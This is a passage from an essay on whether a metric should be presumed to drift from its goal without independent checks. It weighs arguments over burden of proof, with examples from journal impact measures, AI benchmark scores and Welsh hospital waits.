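The two sides can therefore agree that there is a pressure, that failure depends on conditions, and that checking a metric requires looking outside it. They still disagree about what to do when nobody has checked or can check. John and colleagues endorse the advice of two writers on Amazon's management methods, who say that unless someone regularly validates a metric by independent means, its users should "assume that over time something will cause it to drift". This advice puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the metric.

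Developers know how hard they have pushed a metric, and outsiders usually don't. Developers are therefore best placed to notice a failure, but they may also gain from ignoring it. Watve, another commentator, points out that journals and the researchers who publish in them both benefit from an inflated measure of a journal's influence. An AI company and its investors may have a similar shared interest in a high benchmark score. Neth adds a conservative argument that existing arrangements may have reasons behind them, so people should not change them radically if they can't measure everything that matters.

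Those on the contingency side can reply that this presumption would condemn every metric, including the ones that work, if nothing could rebut it. Keeping things as they are can also do harm. Long hospital waits were far more common in Wales, which had no star ratings, than in England. A critic who wants to stop a useful metric should at least be able to name something the metric leaves out that someone could sacrifice to raise the score.

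Where an independent check is possible, the disagreement matters less than it seems. If a check costs £1 million and would prevent an undetected failure that costs £50 million, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of failure is above 2 per cent. An optimist who puts the chance at 5 per cent and a pessimist who puts it at 80 per cent should both pay for the check.

The burden of proof matters most when there is no good way to check whether a metric still tracks its goal, as with an assistant whose advice takes decades to show its effects. Neither the developers nor their critics can prove their case, so whichever side has to do so will lose the argument.
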